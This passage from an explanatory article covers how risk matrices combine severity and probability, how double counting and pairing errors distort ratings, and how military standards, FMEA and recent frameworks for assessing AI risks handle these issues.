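# Severity and probability in AI risk matrices: keeping them separate to avoid double counting

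## What risk, severity and double counting mean

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity or technology, how likely that is and how much damage it would do. Engineers use it for dikes, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and companies, regulators and researchers now use it for artificial intelligence (AI). Most versions treat risk as a combination of probability and severity. The probability of a harm is the chance that it occurs in a stated period. People tend to say "likelihood" when they rate that chance in words or on a scale instead of giving a number. The severity of a harm is how bad it is, given that it occurs. A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell gives a level of risk, such as "low" or "high".

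The scheme works only if assessors rate severity and probability separately. Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely may hesitate to rate its severity "catastrophic", choose "moderate" instead, and then enter the low probability on the other axis. This mistake is called double counting because the low probability reduces the risk rating twice. It distorts the ratings of rare, severe harms most. A related mistake, the pairing error, combines the severity of one outcome with the probability of a different one.

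### Risk as probability times severity

For a single harm with probability p and severity s, the usual formula is

risk = p × s

Probability multiplied by severity gives the expected loss, which is the average loss per trial if the same situation were repeated many times. A one-in-ten chance of losing €100 has an expected loss of €10. In 1,000 trials, about 100 would end in a loss, for a total of about €10,000, or €10 per trial.

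The idea comes from gambling. In *The Doctrine of Chances* (first published in Latin in 1711 and in English in 1718, according to the Mathematical Association of America), Abraham de Moivre treated the risk of losing a sum as the reverse of the expectation of winning one. He measured it by multiplying the sum at stake by the probability of losing it. In one example, player A stakes £5 against player B's £3 and has four chances in six of winning. A's risk is £5 × 2/6, or about £1.67. A's expectation of winning B's stake is £3 × 4/6, or £2, so the game favours A by a third of a pound.

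De Moivre also gave a reason for multiplying. Suppose one of five people will receive £100, and each has an equal chance. They could agree to split the money, at £20 each, and because their chances are equal, nobody would gain or lose by the agreement. One chance in five of £100 is therefore worth £20. If two of the five give their chances to a third, that person holds three chances in five, worth £60.

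Most activities can go wrong in more than one way, so the full formula adds up the products:

total risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, uses this calculation as its main definition. Engineers usually state the probability per year and the damage in money, so the result is in euros per year.

De Moivre noticed that this addition can count the same payment twice. He imagined two independent events, one with a probability of 3/5 and the other with a probability of 4/9. If each event pays £90, the expectations are £54 and £40, which add up to £94. If the £90 is payable only once, whichever event happens, £94 is too much because it counts the payment twice when both events happen. The second event then adds a payment only if the first doesn't happen, which has a probability of 2/5, so it adds 2/5 × £40 = £16 and the total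 is £70. The same holds for losses. An analyst who adds up outcomes has to define them so that no two cover the same case.

### Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios

Not everyone defines risk as the product of probability and severity. The best-known alternative, from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), starts with three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The analyst answers by listing scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. Each entry is a "triplet", and the risk is the complete set of triplets.

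Kaplan and Garrick prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, because multiplying the two treats a rare, very damaging scenario as equal to a common, mild one. A harm of size 10 with probability 0.5 and a harm of size 1,000 with probability 0.005 both have an expected loss of 5, but a hospital or a bank would prepare for them differently. The problem gets worse with many scenarios, because the sum is only an average. TU Delft likewise says of its own definition that a single figure does not show whether the risk comes from many small losses or a few enormous ones.

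Kaplan and Garrick recommend a risk curve instead of the average. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and plots, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. An analyst who is also unsure of the probabilities needs a family of curves instead of one. Kaplan and Garrick allow the curve to be reduced to a number with a utility function, which assigns a weight to each amount of damage, but they warn that this discards a great deal of information.

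Their objection is about how much a single number can convey, not about the arithmetic of expected loss. Expected loss is still a reasonable way to compare two risks if the reader can also see the figures behind it. Double counting is a problem under either definition, since anyone who lowers the severity of a consequence because it is unlikely has put a wrong value in the list before multiplying anything.

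The triplets also make it easier to see which adjustments to severity are legitimate. A government may judge one accident with 1,000 deaths to be more than 1,000 times as bad as an accident with one death, and weight its severity scale accordingly. This is legitimate because the judgment is about damage and doesn't depend on how likely the accident is. Lowering the severity rating because the accident is very rare would count probability twice, since it already has its own column.

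### Severity takes the harm as given

The field's vocabulary itself causes confusion. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and advised authors to choose their own definitions and explain them. Kaplan blamed half of the world's problems, not entirely seriously, on people using the same words with different meanings. The terms for severity vary too. Some frameworks use "gravity" or "scale" to mean severity as a whole, while others use them for only one part of it.

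ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international product safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and "the severity of that harm". The EU AI Act uses nearly the same words. The word "that" makes clear that the probability and the severity refer to the same harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Guide 51 definition and describes AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the potential severity of their outcomes.

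Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. It can be uncertain. A house fire may cost €20,000 or €200,000, and Kaplan recommends a probability curve over the possible amounts in such cases. Those probabilities assume there has been a fire, and the chance of having a fire belongs on the probability axis.

In practice people lose track of this because harm comes at the end of a chain, and they can rate any link in it. A hazard is a source of danger. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the ocean, which poses a great risk to someone crossing in a rowing boat and a small one to someone on an ocean liner. A hazardous event, such as a leak or an engine failure, can lead to harm but need not. The harm is the drowning, injury or financial loss. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), describes a similar sequence in its guidance on safety risk, where hazards are conditions that can contribute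 to errors or failures in the system, which can result in accidents or incidents. Assessors estimate severity from the types of outcome at the end of the sequence.

The agency's severity levels for drones work the same way. UC Drones' *FAA Risk Hazard Analysis* reports that "minimal" severity means discomfort to people on the ground, while "minor" severity means non-serious injury to three people or fewer. An assessor can apply both descriptions without knowing how often drones crash.

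With AI systems, the beginning of the chain often gets the most attention because developers can measure what a model is able to do far more easily than what will result from it. Touzet and colleagues object to treating these measurements as measures of risk. They argue that a capability is a source of risk, and that a capability score is one input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. Suppose a model can write working malicious software. The hazardous event might be a break-in at a hospital's computer network, and the harm would be what happens to patients whose treatment the break-in delays. In casual speech, "high severity" could describe the capability, the break-in or the harm to patients, but under the definition it applies only to the harm.

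The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* makes the same distinction, noting that the matrix is sometimes called a "hazard ranking matrix" but strictly applies to accidents, because a hazard has only the potential for harm. Each axis typically has three to eight bands. Where the bands have numerical limits, each is usually ten times the one below it, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. The ministry therefore regards the matrix as a coarse tool for deciding which risks to look at first. Such a tool can tolerate some imprecision in the ratings, but counting a probability twice is more serious because it can shift a risk by several bands.

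### What happens when probability enters twice

Suppose an assessor rates severity after already discounting it for probability. The severity on record is no longer s but p × s. The assessor, or a colleague who takes the rating at face value, then multiplies by the probability in the normal way:

p × (p × s) = p²s

The result is too small by a factor of p. For a harm with an even chance of occurring, that halves the answer. For a one-in-a-hundred harm it divides the answer by 100. The error therefore does not cancel out when people compare risks, as a uniform understatement would. Two harms are enough to show it:

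| | Probability | Severity | Correct risk (p × s) | With double counting (p² × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harm B | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

Harm B is the larger risk, with twice the expected loss of A. Double counting makes it look 25 times smaller than A, so anyone who works down the list from the top will deal with A first and may never reach B.

A is 50 times as likely as B, so B is the greater risk whenever it is more than 50 times as severe. With double counting, B ranks higher only if it is more than 50 × 50 = 2,500 times as severe. Double counting therefore puts the two harms in the wrong order whenever B is between 50 and 2,500 times as severe as A, as it is here, at 100 times. This range widens as the harms' probabilities get further apart, so a list that mixes everyday faults with rare disasters is especially prone to this error.

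Many organisations use ratings instead of multiplying, but they can make the same error. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a matrix from the International Maritime Organization in which the user adds a frequency index, from 1 to 7, to a severity index, from 1 to 4. The indices behave like logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. A catastrophic accident (4) with a "remote" frequency (3) scores 7, and a minor accident (1) that is "reasonably probable" (5) scores 6. If the assessors lower the catastrophe's severity to "moderate" (2) because it is remote, its score drops to 5, below that of the minor accident. If they instead raise the minor accident's severity to "moderate" because it happens often, it scores 7, the same as the correctly rated catastrophe.

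Fifty minor injuries in a year add up to more harm than one, which may be part of why people rate frequent harms as more severe. An assessor can rate the fifty as a single, larger harm, but must then pair that rating with the probability of fifty injuries in a year, not the much higher probability of at least one.

Double counting can come from the data as well as from confused definitions. If a computer outage costs €10,000 each time and has a probability of 0.2 in any year, the expected loss is €2,000 a year. If the finance department supplies that €2,000 as "the typical annual cost of outages" and someone enters it under severity, multiplying by 0.2 again gives €400. Checking the units can reveal the error. Severity should be in euros per outage, or deaths per accident, whereas a figure in euros *per year* already includes a frequency.

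The ministry warns that experts who know the layout of the matrix may also lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that lower the apparent risk and so attract less scrutiny from management. Severity estimates are easy to lower in this way, because "it would never get that bad" is often a claim about probability even though it sounds like one about damage.

### Each probability enters exactly once

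The chain from hazard to harm usually contains several probabilities, which can be miscounted in more than one way. TU Delft splits the probability of a flood disaster into three factors: the probability of a high water level, the probability that a dike breaks given the high water, and the probability of a given number of deaths given the high water and the broken dike. Because each later factor is conditional on the earlier steps, multiplying the three gives the probability of the whole scenario.

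An analyst can divide a chain of events into probability and severity at any point, as long as each probability in the chain enters the calculation exactly once. Suppose, with invented figures, that high water has a probability of 0.01 a year, that one high water in ten breaks the dike, and that a broken dike kills 50 people. Severity per dike failure is 50 deaths, and the matching probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Severity per high water is 5 deaths on average, and the matching probability is 0.01. Either pairing gives 0.05 deaths a year. Multiplying the 5 deaths by 0.001 would be wrong, because it counts the one-in-ten chance of a break twice.

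De Moivre worked through the same choice for a player who receives £90 only if two events both happen, with probabilities of 3/5 and 4/9. Multiplying the prize by both probabilities gives 3/5 × 4/9 × £90 = £24. Alternatively, the player can suppose that the first event has already happened, which makes the prospect worth 4/9 × £90 = £40, and then multiply by the first event's probability to get 3/5 × £40 = £24. The £40 corresponds to an average severity and already includes the 4/9. Multiplying it by both probabilities would count the 4/9 twice and give about £10.67.

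Most hazardous events can end in more than one way, and this is where pairing errors arise. Take a system that fails with a probability of 0.01. Of its failures, 90% cost 1 (in thousands of euros, say) and 10% cost 100. The mild outcome therefore has a probability of 0.009 and the serious one a probability of 0.001. The average cost of a failure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. Four calculations all look plausible on paper:

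| Severity | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome's own cost | Each outcome's own probability | 0.009 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.109 |
| Average cost of a failure (10.9) | Any failure (0.01) | 0.109 |
| Worst case (100) | Any failure (0.01) | 1 |
| Average cost of a failure (10.9) | Serious outcome (0.001) | 0.0109 |

The correct answer is 0.109. Multiplying the worst-case cost by the probability of any failure gives a figure about nine times too high, because it leaves out the 10% and so treats every failure as the worst case. Multiplying the average cost by the probability of the serious outcome gives a figure ten times too low. This is double counting, because the 10% enters twice, once in the average of 10.9 and again in the 0.001. The two wrong answers differ almost a hundredfold, though both use the same facts about the system.

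The average cost of 10.9 is an expected severity, an average of severity levels weighted by their probabilities. It therefore already includes probability, which is fine as long as the analyst pairs it with the probability of the event the average covers, in this case any failure at all. Kaplan and Garrick would point out that no failure ever costs 10.9, and that a reader who sees only the average cannot tell that one failure in ten costs 100.

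A matrix makes the choice harder, because it normally has room for only one point per issue. The UK Ministry of Defence lists this among the method's disadvantages, giving the example of a fire, which can end in anything from no harm to several deaths. It can be difficult to decide which combination of likelihood and consequence to plot. Plotting the serious outcome at its own probability works well enough for the system above, where it accounts for 0.1 of the total expected loss of 0.109. It would work badly if only one failure in a thousand caused a loss of 100 and the rest caused a loss of 1, because the serious outcome would then make up about 9% of the expected loss. Plotting several points avoids this problem but allows what the ministry calls "accident splitting", where an analyst divides one issue into several accidents and can make each look like a smaller risk.

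Many assessors rate only one bad outcome, and the choice of outcome matters. *Risk Assessment*, by Haugen and Rausand, distinguishes the worst-case scenario, which has the highest physically possible consequence regardless of likelihood, from the worst *credible* scenario, which has the highest plausible consequence. Deciding what is credible requires a judgment of probability before any rating begins. That judgment selects the outcome and need not change its severity rating, so it is not double counting in the sense of p²s, but it does exclude the least likely disasters from the assessment. The assessor then needs the likelihood of the selected outcome, not of the hazardous event that could lead to it. The event's likelihood is usually easier to find, but it is always at least as high as the outcome's and often much higher.

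## The military safety matrix and its use for AI

Several proposals for rating AI risks borrow from MIL-STD-882, a US military standard for the safety of weapons, vehicles and other equipment. The Department of Defense published the current edition, MIL-STD-882E, as *System Safety* (2012), and the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) amended it. Contractors must follow the standard's core sections when a defence contract calls for it.

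The standard's central term is "mishap", an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. The standard defines both severity and probability in terms of the mishap, so the two ratings apply to the same event, much as in ISO/IEC Guide 51. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes these definitions from the amended version and finds them relevant to self-driving vehicles. It also notes that the standard aims at *acceptable* risk, a military peculiarity that arises because commanders may knowingly take a risk to get equipment they urgently need.

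### How to read a cell

The standard has four severity categories. Meeting any one of the criteria in a row is enough to place a mishap in that category.

| Severity category | People | Environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
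| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness with at least one lost work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness without a lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

These descriptions do not depend on how likely the mishap is. A fatal accident is Catastrophic whether its probability is one in two or one in a billion. Each description opens with "could result in", and the second also contains "may", but these words indicate only that a result is possible.

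Probability has its own scale. For a single item, such as one vehicle, Frequent (A) means the mishap is likely to occur often during the item's life, Probable (B) that it will occur several times, and Occasional (C) that it is likely to occur at some point. Remote (D) means unlikely but possible. Improbable (E) means so unlikely that assessors can assume it won't happen, which generally corresponds to a probability of less than one in a million. A second set of descriptions applies to a whole fleet, where even a rare fault may occur regularly. Level F is only for hazards that designers have removed altogether, so a hazard controlled by training, warnings or protective equipment can't be rated F.

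A table then converts each pair of ratings into a risk level:

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

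A fatal mishap with a remote probability has the code 1D and the risk level Serious. The code shows both ratings next to the result, and because it joins a number to a letter, assessors aren't tempted to multiply them. Only negligible harms can have the level Low. The extra caution about worse harms is therefore visible in the matrix's cells, and assessors don't need to add it to their ratings.

Suppose an assessor lowers the severity of a fatal mishap from Catastrophic to Critical because its probability is Remote. This counts the low probability twice, changing the code from 1D to 2D and the risk level from Serious to Medium. If the mishap is Improbable, the same double counting leaves the level at Medium, but it can still do damage because the standard also uses severity on its own. The standard calls a component or function "safety-critical" if the mishap would be Catastrophic or Critical,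 regardless of probability. It also advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment for hazards in those two categories. Neither provision applies to a fatal hazard that someone has marked down to Marginal.

The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a very similar table from Issue 2 of the British standard Def Stan 00-56. It has the same four severity names, risk classes from A to D, and an additional probability level called "Incredible". If classes A to D correspond to High, Serious, Medium and Low, the two tables agree in 16 of the 20 cells they share. A catastrophe whose probability is rated "Incredible" is still in class C, one above the lowest class.

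In both countries the result determines who has to approve the risk. The British class sets the level of management, and the US standard requires a representative of the equipment's users to formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. This gives assessors a reason to aim for a particular cell, a bias the ministry warns about when experts know the matrix in advance. US assessors almost certainly know it, because it is in the mandatory part of the standard. The ministry treats estimation as a separate step before the matrix, and accepts accident records and fault models, which leave less room for bias, as well as expert judgement. It also suggests plotting uncertain risks with error bars, so that managers can see when an estimate straddles a boundary.

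### The worst credible outcome

Almost any hazard could kill someone through an unlucky enough sequence of events, so a literal reading of "could result in" would make nearly everything Catastrophic. The core sections of 882E have assessors identify the potential for death, injury, environmental damage or financial loss, but they include no rule for how far-fetched an outcome can be and still count.

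A common convention fills the gap by rating the worst credible outcome. Hardware AI Review's *What Is MIL-STD-882E?* presents this as the standard's own rule, although the core sections do not contain it. Its example is a failure that usually just turns on a warning light but can, in specific conditions, cause a fuel leak and a catastrophic fire. Under the convention, this failure is rated Catastrophic because of the possible fire, regardless of the usual outcome.

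That rating is sound as long as the probability is also the fire's. Suppose the failure is Probable and the fire Remote. The matrix gives different answers depending on what the assessors combine:

| What the assessors combine | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the fire, probability of the fire | 1D | Serious |
| Severity of the fire, probability of the failure | 1B | High |
| Severity of the fire lowered to Marginal because it is rare, probability of the fire | 3D | Medium |
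| Severity of the usual outcome, probability of the usual outcome | 4B | Medium |

The second row shows the pairing error and the third shows double counting. The warning light's rating in the fourth row is correct, but it leaves out the fire, as happens if the team decides that the fire isn't credible.

"Credible" sets a probability threshold without giving a number. If one team sets it at one in 100,000 and another at one in ten million, one can rate a failure Catastrophic and the other can rate the same failure Negligible without either breaking a rule. The matrix hardly needs such a threshold, because it already has a column for mishaps with a probability below one in a million and rates the severe ones Medium. A team that discards those outcomes as not credible leaves that column empty. For a new technology with no accident record, teams have little except opinion to decide where the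 threshold should be.

### Control instead of probability for software

The standard drops the probability axis for software. The Department of Defense explains that a single software function's chance of failure is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. Engineers can measure how fast hardware wears out across many identical parts, but software is usually written for one application, and a design error in it will produce the same failure whenever the triggering conditions arise.

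Assessors instead rate how much control the software has over equipment that could cause harm. "Autonomous" software controls the equipment with no possibility of planned intervention to prevent a mishap. "Semi-autonomous" software also controls the equipment, but there is time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. "Redundant fault tolerant" software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and several independent safeguards are in place. "Influential" software only provides safety-related information that an operator may use. Software in the last category has no safety impact.

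A second matrix combines the degree of control with the usual severity categories and gives an index from 1 to 5, which sets the amount of checking required. For a potentially catastrophic mishap, autonomous software has index 1, and the developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the software is only influential, the index is 3 and they can leave out the analysis of design and code. According to the standard, this table looks like the risk matrix but does not measure risk. If the developers skip the required work, however, the software's contribution to risk is recorded at the level that matches the index, which is High for index 1.

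Using control categories avoids inventing a failure rate, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats the categories as relevant to AI. They still contain some information about probability, because a software fault is less likely to end in a mishap when a person or a safety mechanism can intervene. Someone who chooses a lower control category because an operator would catch the error, and then lowers the severity for the same reason, has counted the operator twice.

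### Khlaaf's matrix and later versions for AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security company Trail of Bits, adapts the military matrix to general-purpose AI models, building on an earlier framework for models that write code. It keeps the four-by-five grid and codes such as 2C but rewrites the severity categories. Death and permanent total disability remain Catastrophic. Critical now includes incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may result in mental or physical harm, as well as serious errors that affect many people. Errors that affect a few people are one category lower. The paper drops the dollar thresholds, so assessors have to judge whether a loss of assets is "significant" or "moderate".

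Khlaaf also requires assessors to describe the system's operating setting, including its application, its users and the groups it could harm. A model with several intended uses needs a separate assessment for each. In one example, a user applies a skin cancer classifier to non-white skin, but its training data under-represents some groups. The possible harm is a missed cancer, and the code is 2B, which would be High in the military table.

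The likelihood axis is less developed. Khlaaf calls estimating the probability of AI failures an open problem and leaves it outside the paper's scope. The matrix uses frequency as its second axis, although 882E dropped frequency for ordinary software because it was so hard to estimate.

The paper's wording also makes the pairing error easy to make. Khlaaf describes risk as the probability of a hazard condition multiplied by its severity, whereas the military standard uses the probability of the mishap. In one example, a language model's answers contain bias that harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity as Critical, because the bias may lead to physical or mental injuries to multiple people, and the likelihood as Occasional, between one in 1,000 and one in ten. If that range describes how often answers are biased, it is much too high for how often they lead to injuries.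 For example, if one answer in 100 is biased and one biased answer in 100,000 leads to such injuries, the probability of that harm is one in ten million per answer.

Even that figure can be misleading, because a popular model gives so many answers. A billion answers a year would lead to about 100 cases of injury, or roughly two a week. The military standard handles this by describing likelihood separately for single items and for fleets. An AI matrix has to specify whether its likelihood refers to one answer, one user or everything the model does in a year, because that choice can move the rating from one end of the scale to the other.

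A more recent version of the matrix, in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), leaves out probability for now. It adapts the four military categories to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Critical failures produce materially incorrect results, while Marginal failures produce results that are degraded but usable. Each definition also includes a response, such as human review for Critical failures. The ministry's concern about bias therefore applies here too, because whoever sets the level knows how much work it will create.

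Boston and colleagues tested the scheme on an unfinished auditing system that processed synthetic company documents. In 220 runs, automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings. The 243 rated Critical went to human investigators, and the 10,210 rated Marginal went to automated tracking. Stray files created by the test software accounted for 220 of the Critical findings, and the other 23 were about the system itself.

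The plan is to add probability and exposure once there is enough data from different versions of the system. Until then, findings are rated by severity alone, which avoids double counting but does not rate risk. Most of the Marginal findings occurred because the system treated every document as an invoice. The monitor for this error raised about 46 findings in every run, and all of them went to automated tracking because only their severity was considered. In the military matrix, a Frequent Marginal harm is rated Serious, the same level as an Occasional Critical harm.

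### Why separate axes are not enough

A matrix can mislead even when the assessor keeps severity and probability separate. Cox (2008) noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that standards such as 882C, an earlier edition of the military standard, had encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices, though hardly any rigorous research had checked whether they improve decisions. His mathematical analysis found two main weaknesses.

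The first is poor resolution, which means that very different risks can receive the same rating. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. In 882E, eight of the 20 cells are Medium, and they include both a fatal accident with a chance below one in a million and minor damage that happens constantly. The top severity category also has no upper limit, so one death and 10,000 deaths are both Catastrophic. This matters for AI because the harms that worry people most could be far larger than those of a vehicle accident.

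Poorly chosen probability bands have a similar effect. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* presents the military levels alongside a NASA scale whose upper bands are each 20 percentage points wide. The second-lowest band runs from 20% to 40%, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance both fall in the lowest band.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when hazards' frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards tend to be rarer. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's argument, explains that the usual estimates of ranking errors assume that probability and impact are independent and evenly spread. Real hazards often violate these assumptions, since small accidents tend to be more common than disasters.

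A small matrix is enough to show the effect. Let probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and call anything above 0.5 "high". A hazard is Low risk if both ratings are low, Medium if one is high, and High if both are. Now suppose that for every hazard on the list, probability and severity add up to 0.75:

| | Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Matrix level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Low |
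| Hazard B | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Hazard C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Hazard A has more than twice the expected loss of the others but the lowest rating. In any such list, every Low hazard has an expected loss of at least 0.125 and every Medium hazard has less. Anyone who uses this matrix to decide whether a Low or a Medium hazard is worse will therefore always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

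Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives a more practical example, credited to Cox. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under 882C, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small spill's severity is Negligible, which makes its risk Medium, while the large spill's is Marginal or even Critical, which makes its risk High. But the first machine spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

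The order would also be wrong under 882E, where the same ratings give Medium for the small spills and Serious or High for the large one. The error arises because the top frequency band includes both something that happens 840 times a week and something that happens once. It is not due to double counting, since probability has entered only once. The example assumes that damage depends only on the total amount of fuel. If a stream can cope with a steady trickle but would be poisoned by ten pounds at once, the matrix may have ranked the spills correctly.

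Krisper objects more broadly to arithmetic with ordinal scales, on which a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of methods for general-purpose AI, describes a matrix that multiplies two scores from 1 to 5. In its example, likelihood 1 means a chance below 1% and likelihood 5 a chance above 90%, while severity 1 is a mild inconvenience and severity 5 is a death or a loss of more than $10 million. A death with a chance just under 1% therefore scores 5, the same as a mild inconvenience with a chance above 90%. The military standard's lettered codes avoid the multiplication, but they keep the sharp boundaries that Krisper also criticises. For an Occasional accident, raising the estimated loss from $999,000 to $1 million changes the risk level from Medium to Serious.

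### Matrices as a first filter

Defenders of matrices can accept most of this criticism because they expect less from the method. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, lists Cox's criticisms and agrees that matrices can mislead when their users are inexperienced or biased. The UK Ministry of Defence treats matrices as a first sift and values them for explaining safety issues to non-specialists. It advises against using them to measure absolute risk, to add up the risks of a whole system, or as the only method for complex or high-consequence issues.

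For this kind of screening, a matrix mainly has to separate the extremes. Under two of the conditions that Krisper reports from Cox's work, every risk in the top level should be greater than every risk in the bottom level, and a small change in the ratings should never move a risk directly between those levels. The 882E table meets the second condition because no High cell touches a Low one. Whether it meets the first depends on the numbers behind the probability levels. The standard requires programmes to document any such numbers and generally recommends measured frequencies over verbal descriptions.

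Rating a fuel spill one level too high or too low does little harm if engineers go on to examine the risks in both levels. The matrix fails as a filter when a serious risk ends up at the bottom of the list and nobody looks at it again. Defining clearly which event assessors are rating helps prevent this, but adding precision within the middle levels doesn't.

Krisper would prefer to replace matrices with fully quantitative methods that estimate ranges of probabilities and losses and simulate the results, though he acknowledges that these methods can also miss important factors. Advanced AI adds a further difficulty, because many of the harms have never occurred. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a compromise based on methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the path from a feature of the AI system to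 a harm in society, place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Tracing the path makes it harder to attach the likelihood of an early step to the severity of the final harm. The severity bands can also extend to cover the largest harms, whereas the military scale ends at the first death or at $10 million.

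## Failure analysis in manufacturing and medical devices

The military matrix uses a single probability for the whole path from a hazard to a mishap. Car and medical device manufacturers divide that path into stages and assess each one separately. This shows what each safeguard achieves, but it also gives assessors more chances to count the same safeguard twice.

### Three ratings for every failure

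Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding weak points in a product or production process before they cause trouble. A team lists the ways each part or step could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure, and gives three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is. Occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection is how well the planned checks would catch the problem, and its scale runs in reverse, so 10 means the checks would probably miss it. The traditional method multiplies the three:

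risk priority number (RPN) = severity × occurrence × detection

The RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team addresses the faults with the highest numbers first. Occurrence and detection both describe probability, and together they represent the chance that a fault occurs and goes undetected.

FMEA has some use in AI, and at least one AI company also scores hazards on three factors. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) list two adaptations of FMEA to AI, one by Li and Chignell and one by Raji and colleagues. But they don't include FMEA among the ten techniques they select for companies building advanced AI, and they exclude methods designed for hardware reliability.

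By convention, the team rates severity from the effect alone. Slides from AIAG and VDA (2019), the American and German car industry bodies behind the current handbook, describe severity as a rating "of Effect" and occurrence as a prediction of whether the cause will arise. The slides list two ways to reduce risk, making the failure less likely and making detection more robust, neither of which changes how bad the effect is.

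A hypothetical supplier makes brake hoses. If the metal fitting at the end of a hose is too loose, the hose can burst and leave the driver without brakes. The supplier buys a press that controls the force on every fitting, and loose fittings become rare.

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new press | 10 | 6 | 5 | 300 |
| With the press, rated correctly | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
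| With the press, severity also lowered | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |

The fall in occurrence from 6 to 2 already accounts for the press's full effect. The last row also lowers severity from 10 because a burst hose is now unlikely, which counts that effect twice. A driver whose hose bursts is in as much danger as before. The error also changes the order of work. A rattling dashboard with ratings of 3, 6 and 4 has an RPN of 72, so it ranks below the hose in the correct version and above it in the incorrect one.

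A redesign can legitimately lower a severity rating if it changes what happens after the failure. With two separate brake circuits, a burst hose leaves the driver with weaker brakes instead of none. The team can give that effect a lower severity rating, but must then list the failure of both circuits as a separate entry, with a severity of 10 and a much lower occurrence rating.

### From multiplication to a priority table

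Krisper's objection to arithmetic with ordinal ratings applies strongly to FMEA, which multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detection to get a risk priority number (RPN). The 1,000 possible combinations produce only 120 different RPNs, with none between 900 and 1,000. The effect of raising one rating by a point also depends on the other two. Raising severity from 9 to 10 adds 4 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 2, and 64 if both are 8.

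A bigger problem is that equal products can hide unequal risks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two failures have the same detection rating:

| | Severity rating | Cost | Occurrence rating | Probability | Severity × occurrence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 8 | €100,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 32 | €10 |
| Failure B | 4 | €100 | 8 | 1 in 50 | 32 | €2 |

A and B tie, although A's expected loss is five times B's. Each step up on scales like these represents a large multiple, so adding the ratings would make more sense, as the International Maritime Organization's matrix does.

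Ties in the risk priority number (RPN) matter most when one of the failures can kill. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with another rated 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240. In the first case, checks catch almost every defective item, but any that escape can kill a customer. In the second, checks catch very few, but the worst result is a minor annoyance. Users of the older method partly addressed this problem with a rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention regardless of its RPN.

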